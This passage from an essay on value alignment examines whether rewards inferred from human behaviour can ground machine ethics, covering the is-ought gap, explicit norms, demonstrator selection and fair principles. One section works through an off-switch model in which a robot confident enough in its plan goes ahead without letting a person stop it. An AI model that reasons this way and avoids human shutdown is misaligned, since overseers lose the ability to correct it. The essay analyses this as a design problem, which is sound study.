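A reward function that depends only on who ends up with what cannot explain such a change. In the Boltzmann model, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the rewards of those options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of players give a dollar and 40 per cent give nothing. The experimenter then lets players take a dollar, and 30 per cent do. The model predicts that the rest will divide as before, with 42 per cent giving and 28 per cent leaving the money alone. If instead 20 per cent give and 50 per cent leave the money alone, the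 first game implies that players prefer giving a dollar to giving nothing, and the second implies the reverse.

One explanation is that giving nothing is the meanest option in the first game but shows restraint in the second. In the cooking game, players could withhold onions but could not steal them. A player who never shared may therefore have chosen the meanest option, or may have thought that leaving the other chef's onions alone was decent enough.

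*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Bostyn and Roets's reply to Colman, Gold and Pulford, draws a similar distinction between taking away a benefit and inflicting harm. In one of Colman and his co-authors' experiments, participants affected how many extra charity meals children would receive, so the children gained whatever the participants chose. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people may respond differently when they have to hurt someone. If so, a reward function inferred from choices about onions may be a poor guide to how people treat a risk of injury.

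Framing can also change what counts as generous. In Lee Cronk's experiment with Maasai men, the first player in a trust game could send money to a second player, who received a multiple of it and could send some back. Cronk told half the players that this was an *osotua* game, after a bond in which people ask for what they need and their partners give it. Those players transferred less. An observer who took larger transfers to mean greater concern would conclude that reminding players of a duty to help had made them less caring. A better explanation may be that osotua calls for gifts that match a need, and nobody in the game had asked for anything.

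Inferred preferences can sometimes predict behaviour under new conditions. Todd and Wolpin's economic model did so in a field experiment, but they fitted it to people who were already making the real decision. The cooking-game experiment included no comparable test of how its players behaved outside the game.

### The is-ought objection

A reward function that predicted people's real conduct perfectly would still not show that the conduct was right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "values". The word can mean whatever people regard as desirable, which researchers can study by watching them, or it can mean ethical principles, which the paper argues nobody can derive from observation alone.

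The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain information that is missing from its premises, so premises that only describe what people do cannot establish what people ought to do. For example, "few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces this point to the philosopher David Hume and adds that more behavioural data cannot solve the problem, because the data record only what people chose.

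A designer could add a premise that connects what players do to what people ought to do. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider whether "machines ought to have our values" would work as that premise. They reject a similar one, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people display, because people often behave badly. They point out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have practised slavery. They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon produced racist messages.

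Kim, Donaldson and Hooker apply the same criticism to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare. A model of those choices is a legitimate summary of what people prefer. But if a culture values members of a minority less, a car that follows that culture's preferences will too. They point out that leaving race out of the dilemmas is itself an ethical choice. It would misrepresent the culture's preferences, and the remaining preferences would still not have passed any ethical test.

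The objection defeats the claim that ethics follows from behaviour, but few designers need it. They could instead assume that people usually choose well when they know the facts, have time to think and gain nothing by choosing badly. Behaviour is then evidence about what is right, though other evidence can outweigh it. This assumption is still a moral judgement, and someone who thinks a society's ordinary habits are unjust can reject it.

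Principles written by hand also need a justification. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose three: that people should be able to generalise the reasons for an action, that actions should maximise utility, and that actions should respect autonomy. They say their aim is to show how principles and observation could work together, not to defend these principles in detail. Each principle would set conditions that a right action must meet, and observation would establish whether an action meets them. For instance, a principle of autonomy might forbid a robot to move an injured man against his will, so the robot would need evidence about what he wants. IRL could help provide that evidence, but the principle would be the reason his wishes matter.

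### Reasons, intentions and counterfactuals

Two people can do the same thing and deserve different moral assessments. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that judging an action means considering not just the movement but also the person's intention, their reasons, the norms that applied, and what they would have done in other circumstances. If a player drops a shelf on a colleague's foot, it matters whether she meant to, why she was lifting it, whether she was allowed to touch it, and whether she would have waited for help if anyone had been nearby.

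Arnold and his co-authors also want an artificial agent to be able to explain its actions. A robot standing in a queue could say that this is how it has learned to queue, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. These answers describe its training, its purpose and the norm it is following. A person who wants to correct the robot needs to know which of them to challenge. An agent that has learned only from behaviour may have learned what to do but not why, and Arnold and his co-authors doubt that people could find and change whatever caused a mistake.

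This criticism does not hold for every inferred reward function. If the function is a weighted sum of named features, a person can read the weights, change one, and compute what the agent would do in some other circumstances, such as when a lift is less likely to succeed. But the results may be arbitrary. As the warehouse example showed, concern for the colleague, pleasure in success and enjoyment of lifting can all explain the same rescues, so the reason an agent gives for freeing the colleague may not be the reason people had.

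Arnold and his co-authors propose storing norms explicitly, in logic, and having the agent maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. In their example, an agent on a grid of nine squares can reach either of two goals, but a rule forbids the nearer one. The agent learns to walk to the other, even if the forbidden goal has a higher reward. People could teach such rules in ordinary language, or a program could infer them from behaviour. A person can cite, question or withdraw an explicit rule, which is difficult to do with the weights of a neural network.

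Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that the rules still leave open what the agent learns within their limits. If it learns further ethical norms by watching people, it again treats what people do as what they ought to do. Explicit rules make an agent easier to question and correct, but being able to state a rule does not show that it is good.

### Serving preferences instead of copying conduct

Stuart Russell responds to the worry that machines will learn from people who behave badly by arguing that a machine should learn what people want in order to help them, without behaving as they do. In one of his examples, an official takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that studied him would learn that he wants his children to be educated, and would look for ways to help without harming anyone else.

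This makes examples such as Tay much less convincing. The same approach produced helpful partners from recordings of mildly spiteful chefs in Villin and Dimitrakakis's simulated kitchen. The approach also changes what the observer needs to know. A robot that serves the trapped colleague needs to know only how much he values his freedom, not how much weight other players put on it.

The principle that a machine should satisfy people's preferences does not come from the data, however. *The Specification Trap* argues that systems of this kind relocate the is-ought gap, because they assume that the human has a utility function worth serving. If a player wants her colleague to stay trapped, a robot that serves only her will leave him there. If it serves both, someone has to decide how to weigh their preferences and whether her spite should count. The economist John Harsanyi argued that spiteful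 preferences should not count, but that is a moral view that a robot could not discover by watching her.

Someone also has to decide whose instructions take priority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a trade-off between how much control a system's designer keeps and how much the system responds to its user. He calls this an ethical question that arises when one considers misuse, and cites Tay as a system that was too responsive.

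He also describes a model of whether a robot will let a person switch it off. A robot that is uncertain about its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational will always allow it, but this is no longer guaranteed if the person is even slightly irrational.

A simple version shows why. Suppose a good plan gains 1 and a bad plan loses 1. The robot believes its plan is good with probability $q$, and believes the person will make the right decision about whether to stop it with probability $r$. Going ahead without permission is worth $2q-1$, while letting the person decide is worth

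$$qr-(1-q)(1-r)=q+r-1.$$

The robot should therefore let the person decide only if $r$ is greater than $q$. If $r$ is 0.9, the robot defers when it is 80 per cent sure of its plan but goes ahead when it is 95 per cent sure. As it learns more about what people want, it has less reason to let them overrule it. If people ought to make the final decision even when the robot is probably right, the designer has to build that in.

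### Choosing the demonstrators

A machine that copies people could copy only those who behave well. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker describe a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that watched pedestrians and learned to keep to the right. They remark that the same wheelchair might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street. The designers got a good result by choosing good examples, which meant applying their own ethical standard.

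One agent in the cooking game was trained only on acts of sharing. Anyone who treats that agent as a model of good conduct has already decided that sharing is better than cooking.

Choosing people by their conduct can also select people with the wrong motives. Arnold and his co-authors describe a simulated shop in which an agent can buy a trinket worth 60 dollars to it for 30, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth $60-100p$, where $p$ is the chance of being caught. Ignoring a small cost for time spent in the shop, stealing is worth more when $p$ is below 0.3. An IRL program trained on an agent's behaviour in a poorly guarded shop would learn to steal.

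Suppose a designer observes only agents that pay. In a shop that catches half of all thieves, stealing is worth 10, less than paying, so even an agent that cares only about its own gain will pay. A program that learned from this agent could start stealing once it worked in a shop without guards. To choose honest demonstrators, the designer would have to know what they do when theft is profitable.

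Another option is to rely on experts, as Susan and Michael Anderson did when they trained a program on the judgements of professional ethicists. They followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that nobody can check whether the experts are reliable without an independent standard of what is right. They add that ethicists often disagree and have intuitions similar to other people's. The ethicists' arguments might still be more useful than their intuitions, because other people can examine an argument without first deciding whom to trust.

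### Judgements instead of actions

A designer could also ask people what is right instead of watching what they do. Going by FeldmanHall and her co-authors' results, an agent that reproduced the average real choice would keep 63 per cent of the money while someone received shocks, whereas one that followed the imagined choices would keep 8 per cent. Most people would probably prefer the second agent. Although the imagined choices predict conduct less accurately, they may be a better guide to the standards people accept.

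The mouse experiment is harder to interpret this way. Students were more willing to redirect the shock when the mice were real, so a designer who prefers the imagined choices would get an agent more reluctant to harm one animal to spare five. Moral philosophers disagree about whether that is an improvement. Bostyn and his co-authors suggest that people may use their answers to imagined dilemmas partly to display virtue, which is another reason not to assume the answers reveal a person's better self.

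Judgements and choices also respond to different considerations. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and were asked either whether an act was acceptable or whether they would do it. Their relationship to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. An agent trained on the judgements would therefore favour people close to its user less than one trained on the choices. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether such favour is a bias or a special duty to friends and family, which the difference between the two sets of answers cannot settle.

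Judgements also depend on the setting. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* compared "should" judgements about an imagined game show with judgements about one that the researchers staged. In the staged version, more people said that someone should press a button if it would harm a player than if it would harm an audience member. In the imagined version, the difference was reversed. A designer who uses judgements still has to decide which setting produces better ones.

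People can also say which of their past choices they endorse, but as the discussion of mistakes showed, a designer then has to decide which of those statements to trust.

### Fair principles and social roles

Even careful judgements differ from person to person. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes ways to combine learning with explicit moral principles, but leaves open which principles an agent should follow and who should decide. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already addressed that question in 2020. He argued that designers should look for fair principles for choosing among values, which people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and that designers need not discover the true morality.

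One method he considers is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. In the warehouse, they would not know whether they would deliver parcels or be trapped under the shelf. If the two positions are equally likely and people want the best average outcome, they will choose a rule of rescue whenever a turn of freedom is worth more than 0.14 parcels to the trapped person.

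The minimum altruism weight that a rescue implied earlier was also 0.14, but here the number is a threshold for how much freedom matters to the colleague, not for how much a player cares about him. Evidence that most players have an altruism weight of 0.05 would show that they break the rule, but it would not be a reason to change the rule.

The calculation still depends on moral assumptions. Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil would give priority to whoever is worst off, which could justify sacrificing many more parcels for a rescue. The calculation also depends on who is placed behind the veil, since including the customers waiting for parcels might change the result.

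Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. They propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards. For a warehouse robot, the standards might include stopping work whenever someone is trapped, regardless of how players in a simulation behave.

This proposal also explains why behaviour in games can mislead. A player has a role too, and its norms may permit ruthlessness that would be wrong in a colleague. The experts who wrote walkthroughs for the text adventures did what a guide to winning requires, even when the quickest way to score involved theft. Simulations could still show how people interpret a standard they have agreed on, or where two of its requirements conflict.

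Agreement on a standard does not make it just. A society that practises slavery has a role for overseers, and slave owners may have negotiated the standards for that role among themselves. Objecting that the slaves should have had a say, or that nobody should be an overseer, requires a moral view about who counts and which roles should exist.
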